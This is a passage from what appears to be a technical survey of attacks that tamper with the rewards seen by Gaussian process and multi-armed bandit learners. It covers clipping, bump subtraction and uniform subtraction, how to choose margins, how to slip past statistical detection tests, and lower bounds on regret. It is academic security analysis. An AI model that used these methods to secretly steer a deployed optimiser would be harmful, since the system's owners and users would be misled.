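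The sharp corners of f keep the arithmetic simple, but a function with corners has no finite RKHS norm under the Matérn kernel with ν = 5/2, so this f is not among the possible objectives for a learner with that kernel. Rounding each corner over a width of 0.02 fixes this. It lowers the true optimum from 1 to 0.975 and the target peak from 0.6 to 0.585, and it changes the costs by similarly small amounts.

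### The cheapest change per query

Clipping makes the smallest change at every input among all false objectives that agree with f inside the region and stay at or below the cap outside it. Han and Scarlett do not prove this, but the proof is short. Let g be any such false objective and x any input outside the region. If f(x) is at or below the cap, clipping changes nothing. If f(x) is above the cap, then g(x) is at most the cap, so g lowers the value by at least f(x) minus the cap, which is the amount clipping subtracts. For a fixed list of queries, clipping therefore makes the smallest total change to the rewards of any attack of this kind.

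The total change to the rewards is the sum of the excesses over all queries to the flat top. Because the learner chooses its queries in response to the readings, an attack that makes a larger change per query may make a smaller total change if it causes the learner to stop querying the flat top sooner.

To estimate roughly how large this effect can be, suppose that the outside part of the example is replaced with the fifteen inputs 0.44, 0.48, 0.52 and so on up to 1, and that the learner treats them as unrelated arms. UCB-type learners pull a bad arm a number of times proportional to 1/gap², where the gap is how far the arm appears to fall short of the best one. If the constant of proportionality is one, a gap of 0.1 means 100 queries.

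With Δ = 0.1, clipping puts five inputs at the cap, each with a gap of 0.1. Their excesses are 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, so the attacker lowers rewards by a total of 100 × 1.3 = 130. Suppose the attacker instead lowers all fifteen inputs by 0.5. The input 0.8 still has a gap of 0.1, so the learner queries it 100 times, which requires a total reduction of 50. But its neighbours 0.76 and 0.84 now have gaps of 0.3, so the learner queries each only about 11 times, and it queries the remaining inputs even less. The total reduction is about 71, even though this attack also lowers inputs that were never a threat. The learner makes about 142 queries outside the target region instead of 579.

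Jun and colleagues object to subtracting a constant because it takes more than necessary from the rewards of arms that are only slightly better than the target. This is true for each pull, but subtracting a constant can still change the rewards less in total when many inputs are above the cap, because clipping makes them all equally hard to rule out. These totals do not carry over directly to a GP learner, because it shares information between neighbouring inputs and needs fewer queries in either case. Han and Scarlett suspect the same effect in one of their tests, where they think the learner spent too long exploring a large flat top.

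### Choosing the margin

The attack fails when Δ = 0 because the cap then equals the value of the target peak, so the flat top ties with it. In the example, f̃ reaches its maximum of 0.6 at the single input 0.2 and also everywhere between 0.72 and 0.88, so maximizing f̃ perfectly does not favor the target region. If half of the learner's 10,000 queries go to the flat top, where the average excess is 0.2, the attacker subtracts a total of 1,000 from the rewards and the learner still chooses the target region in only half of the rounds. Han and Scarlett observed this failure on a one-dimensional test function. With Δ = 0, GP-UCB kept choosing inputs outside the region over the whole horizon, and the attack failed despite large total changes to the rewards.

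A very small margin is almost as bad, because the learner needs many noisy readings to detect a small difference. If Δ falls from 0.1 to 0.01, the average excess on the flat top falls by only 18 percent, from 0.25 to 0.205, but the number of readings needed to tell the flat top from the target peak grows about 100-fold.

Larger margins have two drawbacks. Each query to the flat top requires a larger change to the reward, and the flat top spreads to inputs that were previously below the cap. In the fifteen-input calculation, raising Δ from 0.1 to 0.3 increases the number of capped inputs from five to seven and the sum of their excesses from 1.3 to 2.5. But each capped input takes only 11 queries instead of 100, so the total change falls from 130 to about 28.

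In that calculation, raising Δ further always helps, which is unrealistic because a learner tries some inputs a few times regardless of how bad they look. Jun and colleagues allow for this by adding a constant to the number of pulls. If the constant is ten, the totals for Δ = 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 are about 143, 53 and 64, so 0.3 is the best of the three margins.

This pattern matches what Han and Scarlett found on the same test function. A margin of 17.8 gave the best ratio of success to total tampering. A margin of 42.5 required more tampering without steering the learner noticeably better, because the lower cap also cut into smaller peaks that didn't need lowering. They conclude that an attacker who is unsure should choose a margin that is too large rather than too small. An attacker who knows both f and the learner's algorithm can do better by simulating the search with different margins in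 advance.

For arms with independent rewards, Jun and colleagues calculate how the best margin depends on the horizon T. Against UCB, the best margin and the resulting total change to the rewards both grow like √(ln T), whereas with a fixed margin the total change grows like ln T. In their analysis of a related attack, raising the margin above about σ√(ln T) brings no further benefit. For σ = 0.1 and T = 10,000, this threshold is 0.30, the larger of the two margins in the example.

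A margin that keeps growing makes less sense under the RKHS assumption, which implies that the objective is never below −B. If the cap falls below −B, f̃ is outside the learner's function class.

### Why Theorem 1 does not cover clipping

Clipping meets most of the conditions for a guaranteed attack. f and f̃ never differ by more than f(x*) − f(x̃*) + Δ, and they are equal throughout the region. Inputs on the flat top lie exactly Δ below the maximum, so the margin in the theorem would have to be slightly smaller, such as 0.099 instead of 0.1. However, clipping fails the smoothness condition. Han and Scarlett state in their conference slides that the clipped function is not in the RKHS, and they offer clipping as a practical attack without a guarantee.

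The edges of the flat top cause this. According to *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues, 2025), a one-dimensional function with a finite norm under the Matérn kernel at ν = 5/2 must have three derivatives whose squares have finite integrals. At x = 0.7 in the example, the slope of f̃ changes abruptly from 5 to 0. The second derivative would have to be infinite there, so f̃ has an infinite norm and no choice of B would admit it.

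A jump at the region's border is a more serious violation. It occurs wherever the true value just outside the border is above the cap. The example has no jump because f falls to zero at 0.4. If the attacker had chosen the smaller region [0, 0.3] for the same f, the value at the edge would be 0.3, and with Δ = 0.4 the false objective would drop there from 0.3 to 0.2. If f rises throughout the region and beyond it, the target peak lies on the border and the jump is exactly Δ.

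Kinks are easier to repair than jumps. An attacker can round off the edges of the flat top from below, which lowers a few readings slightly more than plain clipping does. Han and Scarlett do not discuss this variant, but it meets all the conditions of Theorem 1 if the rounded function has norm at most B and f̃ has no jump. The rounded function in the example meets these conditions. Clipping replaces the corner at x = 0.8, where the slope changes by 10, with two corners where it changes by 5. If the attacker rounds these over the same width as the corners of f, the two together add half as much to the squared norm as the one they replace, so the rounded f̃ is smoother than f.

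This works because the example has a pointed peak. If the rival hill is broad and gently curved, cutting off its top creates edges sharper than anything in f, and the norm of the clipped function may well exceed B even after rounding.

Such repairs don't work for the squared exponential kernel. Functions with a finite norm under this kernel are infinitely differentiable, as Kanagawa and colleagues note. They are also analytic, so their values in any small neighbourhood determine them everywhere. Theorem 1 requires f̃ to equal f around the target peak. If both functions are analytic, they must be equal everywhere, and the attacker has changed nothing. So no attack can satisfy the theorem under this kernel unless f already has its maximum in the region. Yet in Han and Scarlett's tests, learners with the squared exponential kernel were the easiest to steer. The smoothness condition therefore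 seems to matter much more for the proof than for the attack's success, at least in searches of a hundred queries.

The Matérn kernel with ν = 1/2 is at the other extreme. In one dimension, it requires only one derivative and permits kinks. Its squared norm combines squared values and squared slopes. Clipping without a jump cannot increase either if the cap is nonnegative, so the clipped function meets the norm condition. But the theorem also requires a limit on the learner's bad queries, and the GP-UCB bound for this kernel grows in proportion to T, so the theorem gives the attacker no guarantee.

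### Why clipping can work against a smooth model

The learner sees only a finite number of noisy readings of f̃ and fits a smooth function to them. GP-UCB does not check whether the readings could have come from a function with a finite norm. In the example, rounding a kink over a width of 0.02 changes f̃ by at most 0.0125. If σ = 0.1, the learner would need 64 readings at the same spot to reduce the standard error of their average to that size. For most of the search, the learner therefore has practically no way to distinguish the clipped function from its rounded version.

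The position of the kinks also helps the attacker, because they lie at the height of the cap, Δ below the target peak. A smooth fit tends to overshoot slightly where a slope suddenly levels off, so the learner may predict values somewhat above the cap near the edges of the flat top. This misleads the learner about the best input only if the overshoot is comparable to Δ.

Bogunovic and Krause (2021), in *Misspecified Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, provide a way to measure the effect of the kinks. They study objectives that are not in the learner's function class but differ by at most ε from some function in it. For many kernels, called universal, this includes every continuous function for any ε > 0, provided that B is large enough. At the same queries and with the same noise, replacing the nearby smooth function with the actual objective shifts the prediction at x by at most

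ε · √(t/λ) · σ_t(x)

With ε = 0.0125 and λ = 1, the shift after 100 queries is at most 0.125 · σ_t(x). In Han and Scarlett's tests, the confidence band at that point extended about 1.6 · σ_t(x) to each side of the prediction, so the kinks could move the prediction by less than a tenth of that distance. After 10,000 queries, the limit on the shift rises to 1.25 · σ_t(x), while the band would extend only about 2.2 · σ_t(x) to each side. This fits the evidence that clipping works in short searches but does not prove that it works in long ones.

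Plain GP-UCB has no guarantee for such objectives. Bogunovic and Krause obtain one by widening its confidence band by the amount of the shift, which requires knowing ε. They also give an elimination algorithm that does not require ε. The regret of both algorithms has an additional term of order ε · T · √γ_T. *Bayesian Optimization on Networks* (2025) extends this kind of analysis to Thompson sampling, again with adjusted exploration weights.

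These results were meant to protect learners from wrong assumptions, but they also imply a partial guarantee for clipping. Every query outside the target region has a regret of at least Δ under f̃, so dividing the regret bound by Δ limits the number of outside queries. As T grows, their share of all queries is at most of order ε · √γ_T / Δ, up to logarithmic factors. If ε is small enough compared with Δ, a learner built to tolerate a misspecified objective will optimize the clipped one and query mostly in the target region. The guarantee is weak because γ_T keeps growing and the attacker must still alter the rewards for some of the remaining outside queries.

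It also does not extend to large jumps. Near a jump, any continuous approximation is off by at least half the jump's height. If the target peak lies on the border, the jump has height Δ, so ε is at least Δ/2 and the bound on the share of outside queries is uninformative once γ_T exceeds a small constant. In practice, the learner is likely to keep querying inputs just beyond the jump. The true values there are at least about as high as the target peak, so the attacker has to change the reward by roughly Δ or more each time.

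When the learner can choose only from a finite list of inputs, kinks and jumps are in principle no longer an obstacle, and only the size of the norm matters. *A Robust Phased Elimination Algorithm for Corruption-Tolerant Gaussian Process Bandits* (Bogunovic, Li et al., 2022) tested clipping on a grid of 100 points, using a squared exponential kernel with length-scale 0.5. Neighbouring points were about 1.1 apart, so their correlation was roughly 0.1. With correlations this weak, the norm is close to the square root of the sum of the squared values, and lowering the high values to a positive cap tends to reduce it. The clipped function is then about as plausible to the learner as the true one, and clipping did make the regret of GP-UCB grow linearly on this grid.

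### What the attacker has to know

The attacker must see each query x_t and know the value of the target peak, f(x̃*), as well as the true value f(x_t) whenever the query falls outside the region. A complete description of f would provide these values, but the ability to look up the true value of any input is enough, even without knowing where the true optimum lies. The attacker needs to know the learner's algorithm or kernel only to choose a good margin.

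Errors in these numbers are harmful mainly when the attacker overestimates the target peak or underestimates a rival. Suppose the attacker in the example uses Δ = 0.1 but believes the target peak is worth 0.7 instead of 0.6. The cap is then 0.6, which leaves no margin, and the attack fails. If the attacker believes the peak is worth 0.5, the cap is 0.4, and the only harm is that the attacker must change the reward by up to 0.1 more per outside query. If the attacker takes f(0.8) to be 0.85 instead of 1, the learner's readings there average 0.65, and 0.8 still looks better than the target peak. A cautious attacker would therefore guess low for the target peak, guess high for its rivals, and choose a generous margin.

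Jun and colleagues consider the oracle attack impractical because real attackers rarely know the true means. Their attacks use only the chosen arm and the noisy reward in each round. The attacker tracks the average of each arm's original rewards and lowers each new reward from a non-target arm just enough to keep that arm's average safely below the target's. Against UCB with two arms, this made the learner pull the target in all but 2 of 10 million rounds, compared with 156 pulls without an attack. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Liu and Shroff, 2019) describes an adaptive attack that works without knowledge of the means or the algorithm. The total change it makes to the rewards also grows only logarithmically with the horizon.

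Both methods rely on the learner pulling the same arm repeatedly, so that the attacker can average out the noise. On a continuous domain, the learner may never query the same input twice. An attacker could fit a separate GP to the untampered readings and clip according to its predictions, but those predictions would be poor early in the search, when the learner makes many of its queries outside the target region.

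Clipping also assumes that the attacker can subtract any amount from a reading. Jun and colleagues point out that bounded or discrete rewards would need a new analysis. On the film service, the attacker with 100 accounts cannot clip a setting that beats the cap by more than 0.04 stars.

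## What clipped rewards hide and what they give away

In the two-hill example, the target peak at x = 0.2 is worth 0.6 and the true optimum at x = 0.8 is worth 1. Clipping with Δ = 0.1 makes every input between 0.7 and 0.9 look worth 0.5. The learner can find the edges of this flat top, but its readings contain no information about where the true peak lies within it.

### Objectives that look the same after clipping

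Let g be any function that equals f inside the target region and wherever f is at or below the cap. On the flat top, g may take any values at or above the cap. Clipping then turns f and g into the same false objective f̃. Both functions have the same target peak, so they have the same cap, and min{f(x), cap} equals min{g(x), cap} at every input outside the target region. Han and Scarlett do not state this result, but it follows from their formula.

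While the attacker's budget lasts, no learner can tell f from g. The learner picks its first input before seeing any reading, so it picks in the same way in both cases. The reading is f̃(x_1) + z_1 in both cases, so the learner picks its second input by the same rule from the same information, and so on through the search. This holds even for a learner that knows the target region, the margin and the attacker's method. Only the amount of budget the attacker uses differs, because f and g exceed the cap by different amounts. If the budget runs out sooner for one of them, the readings differ from then on.

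Suppose the true objective has a peak of 0.75 at either x = 0.75 or x = 0.85. In both cases it falls to 0.5 within a distance of 0.05 and stays there over the rest of the flat top. After the search, the learner must name the best input. It loses at least 0.25 in one of the two cases if it names an input on the flat top, and 0.15 in both if it names the target peak. So in at least one case, the learner loses 0.15 or more with probability at least one half, however long it has searched.

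The learner can't tell whether the attack does any harm. The true values on the flat top might not exceed 0.55, which is above the cap but below the target peak, in which case the target region would contain the true optimum. f̃ might also be the true objective, with no tampering. Only outside information, such as a separate survey of the film service's viewers, could settle the question.

A limit on how fast f can change narrows the possibilities. If the learner knows that the slope never exceeds 5, the true value at an input on the flat top can exceed the cap by at most five times the distance to the nearer edge. A learner certain of a clipping attack could then choose the middle of the flat top, where it would lose at most 0.25, while at the target peak it might lose 0.4.

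### Why a uniform subtraction hides less

An attacker could instead subtract 0.5 from every reading outside the region. The reading at the outside peak, 0.8, would again be 0.5, but the readings at 0.75 and 0.85 would be 0.25, so 0.8 would still look like the best input outside the region. Han and Scarlett note that this attack shifts the function down outside the region without changing its shape. A learner that later discovers the attack can go straight to 0.8.

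The learner may also be able to work out how much the attacker subtracts. The true objective is continuous and equals 0 at the region's edge, x = 0.4, but readings just beyond the edge would average −0.5. The learner could then add 0.5 to all readings outside the region and recover f. It cannot undo clipping this way, because many different objectives produce the same clipped objective.

Subtracting the same amount from every reward can also produce impossible values. If an attacker subtracted 0.6 stars from a film setting with a true average of 1.4, the setting would appear to average 0.8 stars on a scale that starts at one. Clipping never lowers a value below the cap, so the false values look plausible as long as the cap itself is plausible.

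### The flat top as a clue

Every outside input better than the target peak must lie on the flat top, because its true value exceeds the cap. A learner that allows for possible clipping therefore needs to search only an interval of length 0.2, rather than the full length of 0.6 outside the region. If f has several high hills outside the region, clipping cuts them all to the same height, which would be unlikely in an untampered function.

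A larger margin hides more because it widens the flat top, which has a width of 0.16 + 0.4Δ in the example. To get the extra width, the attacker must reduce rewards more. The last column assumes 40 queries spread evenly over the flat top.

| Margin Δ | Cap | Flat top | Reduction at x = 0.8 | Total for 40 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.70 to 0.90 | 0.5 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.66 to 0.94 | 0.7 | 14 |
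| 0.6 | 0 | 0.60 to 1.00 | 1.0 | 20 |

With Δ = 0.6, the cap equals the true value around the hill, so f̃ is zero everywhere outside the region. This removes the edge that showed where the hill was, so a suspicious learner would have to search the whole length of 0.6. The attacker has to change the rewards twice as much as with Δ = 0.1.

A learner can also use up the attacker's budget by repeatedly querying x = 0.8. With a budget of 10 units and Δ = 0.1, this takes only 20 queries, after which readings there average 1. GP-UCB gives the learner no reason to do this, because 0.8 looks worse than 0.2 and each query at 0.8 reduces the uncertainty that might lead to another.

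### Flatness, kinks and noise

Whether a flat stretch is suspicious depends on the kernel. Functions with a finite norm under the squared exponential kernel are analytic, so one that equals a constant c on some interval must equal c on the whole domain. But *Reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces, polynomials and the classical moment problems* (2021) cites a known result that the only constant function with a finite norm under this kernel is zero. A flat stretch at a non-zero height therefore contradicts the learner's assumptions.

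Analyticity also undermines the indistinguishability argument for this kernel. Since f and g agree inside the target region, they can both satisfy the learner's assumptions only if they are the same function. In principle, the learner could ignore all readings from outside the region and extrapolate from those inside, which the attacker leaves unchanged. Karvonen and Oates (2026), in *Why not to use the Gaussian kernel*, give an example in which noise-free readings from one sixteenth of a square leave the squared exponential model with almost no uncertainty well beyond that part, while the uncertainty of two Matérn models rises quickly with distance. They also prove that the squared exponential model's uncertainty still tends to zero everywhere when readings are noisy, but they give no rate, and the number of readings needed may be enormous.

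A plateau could mean either that someone tampered with the rewards or that the learner's kernel is wrong. Karvonen and Oates think a function's values near one point rarely, if ever, determine it everywhere, and they criticize software packages for defaulting to a kernel that assumes they do. A plateau is therefore weak evidence of an attacker unless the learner has independent reasons to trust its kernel.

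Matérn kernels permit flat stretches. A smooth bump of limited width has a finite norm, so one can change f on part of the flat top without changing it elsewhere. The indistinguishability argument then holds exactly if both functions have norm at most B. However, these kernels may rule out the kink at the edge of the flat top. By the smoothness rule of Kanagawa and colleagues, ν = 3/2 and ν = 5/2 exclude such kinks in one dimension, while ν = 1/2 permits them.

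Noise makes all of these signs harder to see. Suppose σ = 0.1 and the learner wants to know whether a hilltop is flat or slightly domed, with its middle 0.02 higher than its edges. It needs about 200 readings in the middle and 200 near the edges before a difference of 0.02 equals two standard errors. With only 40 readings, split evenly, it could easily miss a dome 0.06 high. Rounding off a kink changes the function by even less.

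The flat top is easy to spot when there is little noise. Han and Scarlett added noise with a standard deviation of only 0.01 to their synthetic functions, and on one of these the most efficient margin was 17.8. Two readings from different parts of the flat top would typically have differed by about 0.01. GP-UCB does not look for nearly equal readings like these, but a simple check could have found them.

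An attacker who expects such a check could lower the flat top by slightly uneven amounts, leaving a low dome with its peak in the wrong place. If the extra reduction averages 0.025 per query, the total reduction over 40 queries rises from 10 to 11. Han and Scarlett do not test this disguise, but it seems to add little to the total reduction, and it would mislead a learner that searched the flat top for a peak.

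### Hiding a peak anywhere in the domain

With Δ = 0.6, clipping hides the outside hill completely. Cai and Scarlett (2021), in *On Lower Bounds for Standard and Robust Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, use the same technique to prove that tampering forces a certain amount of regret on every deterministic learner. Their adversary has no target region and pushes every reading to zero until its budget runs out.

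In a simple example, the domain has 100 cells and f is zero except for a bump of height 0.2 in one of them. Rewards are noiseless, and the adversary has a budget of 10. Until that budget runs out, the adversary reduces every reward to zero, so the learner, which is deterministic, makes the same queries wherever the bump is. The adversary uses at most 0.2 of its budget on each query in the bump's cell and none elsewhere, so exhausting the budget takes at least 50 queries in that cell. In 2,500 rounds, the learner can query at most 50 cells that often. If the bump is in one of the other cells, the adversary is still active at the end. The true rewards then total less than 10, because the adversary has removed all of them within its budget. Querying the bump's peak every round would have earned 500, so the regret exceeds 490.

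The general proof has four steps:

1. Take M copies of a bump of height 2ε and centre them on a grid. The copies are far enough apart that no input is within ε of the optimum for more than one of them. The true objective is one of these M functions.
2. At any single input, the absolute values of all M functions sum to at most a constant times ε. Over T queries, the tampering needed to keep all readings at zero, averaged over the M functions, is therefore at most of order Tε/M.
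3. Let T = αCM/ε, with α small enough that this average is at most C/4. By Markov's inequality, no more than a quarter of the functions can require a budget of C or more. For at least half of them, the adversary therefore remains active for all T rounds.
4. For each of those functions, the true rewards at the queries sum to less than C, while always querying the peak would earn 2εT. The regret is more than 2εT − C, which is of order Tε when M is large.

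The third step sets Tε = Θ(CM), where Θ means "of the same order as". It remains to find out how many bumps fit into the domain. Under a Matérn kernel, a bump of height 2ε and norm at most B can have a radius of order (ε/B)^(1/ν), so M is of order (B/ε)^(d/ν). With B fixed, T is then of order C/ε^(1+d/ν). Solving for ε gives (C/T)^(ν/(d+ν)), and multiplying by T gives the regret:

R_T = Ω(C^(ν/(d+ν)) · T^(d/(d+ν)))

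Here Ω means "at least of the order of". No bump with sharp limits has a finite norm under the squared exponential kernel, so Cai and Scarlett use functions whose tails fade quickly but never end. Only about (ln(B/ε))^(d/2) of these fit, which leads to

R_T = Ω(C · (ln T)^(d/2))

Both results assume that C is at least a constant and at most T raised to some power below one. They hold without noise, and even if the learner knows C.

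For two weights and ν = 5/2, the Matérn bound is of order C^0.56 · T^0.44. With C = 10 and T = 10,000, and ignoring constants, this is about 215, compared with about 92 for the squared exponential bound and 10 for an earlier bound by Bogunovic and colleagues, Ω(C). Cai and Scarlett noted a considerable gap between their bounds and what the best robust learners could then guarantee, and later defences have narrowed it. A smooth kernel makes GP-UCB easier to steer, but a rough kernel raises these lower bounds because it allows narrower bumps and so offers more places to hide one.

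The bounds cover only deterministic learners because the adversary in this model is a weak attacker. Against a learner that randomizes, it would have to corrupt the reward by 2ε in every round to hide the peak. Cai and Scarlett do not consider attackers that observe the learner's actions, but their counting argument also applies to them. For any outcome of the learner's random draws, such an attacker can keep all readings at zero for at least half of the M functions. Some function therefore leads to regret of order Tε with probability at least one half.

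### Attacks that pass a statistical test

A learner can also look for signs that the rewards of an input have changed over time. Wang, Wang and Wang (2024), in *Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits*, propose such a test for a finite list of m arms. Whenever the learner has pulled an arm n times, it draws an interval around the arm's average reward, with half-width

β(n) = σ · √((2/n) · ln(π²mn²/(3δ)))

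Without tampering, all these intervals contain the true means of their arms with probability at least 1 − δ. The learner declares an attack if the intervals computed for the same arm at different times have no value in common. In simulations with 10 and 30 arms, this test detected the adaptive attack of Jun and colleagues with high probability. That attack keeps adjusting its reductions, so the rewards from one arm no longer follow a single distribution.

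Wang and colleagues then design an attack that passes the test. For most non-target arms, the attacker chooses how much to subtract from the reward at the first pull, and subtracts the same amount at every later pull. For the very first arm pulled, the attacker instead leaves the first reward unchanged as a reference point, and can afterwards push the arm's average at most about β(1) below that reward without being detected. With the settings used in the simulations (σ = 0.1, ten arms and δ = 0.05), β(1) is about 0.36. If the first reward exceeds the target arm's mean by more than this, an undetected attack on UCB will almost certainly fail.

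Below this limit, the attack succeeds with high probability and its cost grows only like ln T, but stealth slows it down. The bound on non-target pulls contains the term 9σ² · ln T / (β(1) − gap)², where the gap is the difference between the first reward and the target's mean. Over 10,000 rounds, this term is about 26 for a gap of 0.18 and about 510 for a gap of 0.32.

Clipping passes the test without extra tampering, since an attacker who knows the true means can lower each arm's rewards by a fixed amount from the first pull. The rewards are then independent draws with a shifted mean, so the false-alarm guarantee also applies to them. *Adversarial Attacks on Linear Contextual Bandits* (Garcelon, Tarbouriech and colleagues, 2020) makes a similar point about an attack that replaces all non-target rewards with noise around zero. It describes the attack as barely detectable without prior knowledge,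 unless such low rewards are implausible in the application. An attack that adapts over time is easier to notice because the learner can compare old and new averages for the same action.

A clipping attacker is therefore in danger when its budget runs out, because the average reading at x = 0.8 then jumps from 0.5 to 1. *Optimism as a Vulnerability* (Kocabay, Yalçın and Akkuş, 2026) shows how much a sudden change can matter in a repeated game where one player, the deceiver, sets a UCB learner's rewards through its own moves. The deceiver first gives one action high rewards, then switches to moves that serve its own interests while the learner keeps choosing that action because of its good record. A learner that tested for sudden changes gave up the action after three rounds. As a result, the deceiver's average total over 200,000 rounds fell from about 55,000 above the best it could have earned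 with a fixed strategy to about 530 below it.

Some newer attacks include the risk of detection in the attacker's objective. In *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026), the attacker gives detectability an adjustable weight and does less damage to lower the risk. The false data points then lie so close to genuine ones that a standard filter misses them. *Learning to Attack* (2026) describes an attacker that alters the information a bandit learner receives about each user and tunes its priorities with GP-UCB. The attacker put most weight on effectiveness when it faced ordinary learners, and on evading statistical checks when it faced robust ones.

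Han and Scarlett measure how often attacks on Gaussian process bandits succeed and how much tampering they require, but not how easily a learner could detect them. *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection* (2025) likewise assumes a learner that accepts all feedback, and leaves anomaly detection to future work.

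## Subtraction attacks, and how the attacks compare in tests

Clipping has two drawbacks for an attacker. It requires the true value of every outside input that the learner queries, and Theorem 1 does not cover it because the clipped function has kinks. Han and Scarlett also propose attacks of the form

f̃(x) = f(x) − h(x)

where h is zero at least around the target peak. If h consists of smooth bumps over the rival peaks, the attack can meet the conditions of Theorem 1, but the attacker still has to know f. If h is one large constant everywhere outside the region, the attacker needs to know very little about f, but usually has to tamper more.

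### Smooth bumps over the rival peaks

The building block is the bump function

b(x) = exp(−1/(1 − ‖x‖²)) if ‖x‖ < 1, and b(x) = 0 otherwise

The function b has a maximum of 1/e at the origin. All its derivatives tend to zero at the edge of the unit ball, so it joins smoothly to the zero values outside. The function ε · e · b((x − a)/w) is a bump of height ε and radius w centred at a, and the attacker subtracts one such bump for each rival peak.

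Under the Matérn kernel, the norm of this bump is of order ε/w^ν, a result Cai and Scarlett take from earlier work by Bull. The exponent is ν because, for small w, the squared norm behaves like the integral of the squared derivative of order m = ν + d/2. Shrinking a bump from radius 1 to radius w multiplies this derivative by w^(−m) and the volume where it is non-zero by w^d. The squared norm is therefore of order ε² · w^(d−2m), which equals ε²/w^(2ν). With ν = 5/2, removing a peak twice as high with a bump of the same norm requires a radius about 32 percent larger.

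A single bump fits a broad hill badly, so the attacker can instead choose a set S that covers the hill and average a narrow bump of radius w over S (a convolution). After rescaling, the result equals a constant τ inside S and zero outside it, except within w of the edge, where it changes smoothly between the two.

Han and Scarlett state that the norm of this plateau is of order τ · vol(S)/w^ν. Counting derivatives gives the same power of w in one dimension but a larger norm in higher dimensions, because the plateau slopes along the whole edge of S, in a band whose volume is proportional to w instead of w^d. For a set S of fixed size, the norm is therefore of order τ/w^(ν+(d−1)/2). With two weights and ν = 5/2, halving w multiplies the norm by 8, compared with 5.7 for a single bump. The norm is finite for any fixed w, so plateaus are still usable, but the attacker has to make the edges gentler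 than the published formula suggests.

If f and h each have norm at most B/2, as Han and Scarlett assume, then by the triangle inequality f̃ stays within the learner's norm limit B. Other splits of B work equally well. Under the equal split, h never exceeds B/2, so the guarantee does not cover a rival peak that the attacker must lower by more than B/2.

Several rival peaks have to share the allowance. With four peaks, each bump can have a norm of B/8 by the triangle inequality. This limit is stricter than necessary in one dimension with ν = 5/2. The squared norms of non-overlapping bumps add up in that case, so each bump can have a norm of B/4.

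In the two-hill example, the target peak is worth 0.6 and the rival peak at x = 0.8 is worth 1. Subtracting a bump of height 0.5 and radius 0.2, centred at 0.8, lowers the rival to 0.5 and leaves a narrower hill around it. A bump of the same height with a radius of 0.1 covers the inputs that clipping would flatten, but it tapers off too early and leaves shoulders of about 0.54 near x = 0.71 and x = 0.89. This shrinks the target's lead over the rival from 0.1 to less than 0.06. The bump has to be wider than the part of the peak that rivals the target, and the attacker has to know the hill's shape to choose the width.

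A cruder version replaces each smooth bump with a block, which lowers f by a constant inside a ball and leaves it unchanged outside. Blocks are easier to design, but the jumps at their edges violate the norm condition.

### Lowering everything outside the region

*Aggressive subtraction* lowers all outside inputs by the same amount:

f̃(x) = f(x) if x is inside R_target

f̃(x) = f(x) − h_max if x is outside R_target

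The attacker only has to check whether the query lies in the region and doesn't need the true value f(x_t), because the amount subtracted is always the same. To create a margin of Δ, h_max must be at least f(x*) − f(x̃*) + Δ, which is 0.5 in the example with Δ = 0.1. An attacker who knows only that f lies between 0 and 1 can set h_max to 1.1 and be sure of the same margin. The guarantee also requires the region to contain a peak that is high enough compared with its surroundings inside the region.

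The formula creates a cliff of height h_max at the region's border. A second version replaces the cliff with a transition zone, in which h rises smoothly from 0 to h_max. The attacker can build this smoother h by taking a plateau of height h_max over the whole domain and subtracting an equally high plateau over the target region. According to the slides by Han and Scarlett, only the second version has a theoretical guarantee.

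The zone can lie on either side of the border. In the example, h could rise between x = 0.3 and x = 0.4, inside the region. The attacker would then have to alter some readings inside the region, but the target peak at 0.2 would keep its true value. If the zone lies outside, the attacker alters no readings inside the region but lowers those just across the border by less than h_max. The smaller reduction is harmless in the example, where f is zero there, but the attack would fail if a high rival peak stood close to the border.

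The amounts that three of the attacks subtract in the example are as follows, with a margin of 0.1 for each:

| Input x | True value | Clipping | Smooth bump, radius 0.2 | Aggressive subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.65 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

For 40 queries spread evenly between 0.7 and 0.9, clipping uses 10 units of budget, the smooth bump about 18, and aggressive subtraction 20. If the learner also makes 20 queries elsewhere outside the target region, aggressive subtraction uses 30 in total, while clipping still uses 10.

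These totals assume that the learner makes the same queries under every attack. Aggressive subtraction may make the learner stop querying the sides of the hill sooner, as in the fifteen-input calculation. If it reduces the number of outside queries to fewer than 20, it uses less budget than clipping. Whether this happens depends on the objective and the learner, so the comparison needs experiments.

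### How Han and Scarlett set up their tests

Han and Scarlett had no earlier attacks on Gaussian process bandits to compare with, so they compared clipping, smooth bumps, blocks and aggressive subtraction with each other and with two baselines, random changes to the readings and no attack. Because they used aggressive subtraction without the transition zone, the smooth bumps were the only attack in the tests that can satisfy Theorem 1.

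The 11 objectives have between one and six dimensions. Nine are standard test functions or variants of them. The other two come from a simulation in which a robot pushes an object towards a goal. In the three-dimensional version, the learner chooses the robot's starting position and how long it pushes, and the four-dimensional version adds the pushing angle.

The 11 objectives come from only about seven families. In each of two pairs, the objectives use the same function with different target regions, and the robot tasks are closely related. Synthetic1D, defined as (6x − 2)² · sin(12x − 4), has the same formula as the standard Forrester function, which the tests also include as Forrester1D.

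For each objective and each attack, Han and Scarlett tried 30 settings of the attack's main parameter, such as Δ or h_max. They ran each setting under 10 conditions, which differed in the starting points, the instance of the objective and the random seed. Searches in one or two dimensions had 10 starting points and 100 steps, and the others had 50 starting points and 250 steps. They tested smooth bumps and blocks only in one and two dimensions, where a person can plot the function and place the bumps or blocks by hand. The main tests comprise 14,810 searches with GP-UCB, including the baselines.

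The attacker had no fixed budget. Instead, Han and Scarlett recorded two numbers for each search:

success rate = (number of queries in the target region) / (number of queries)

normalized cost = (|c_1| + … + |c_T|) / (f_max − f_min)

The second number is the total tampering divided by the range of the objective, which makes results for different functions comparable. In the two-hill example the range is 1, and a value of 1 would correspond to two clipped queries at the top of the rival hill, or four average queries on the flat top.

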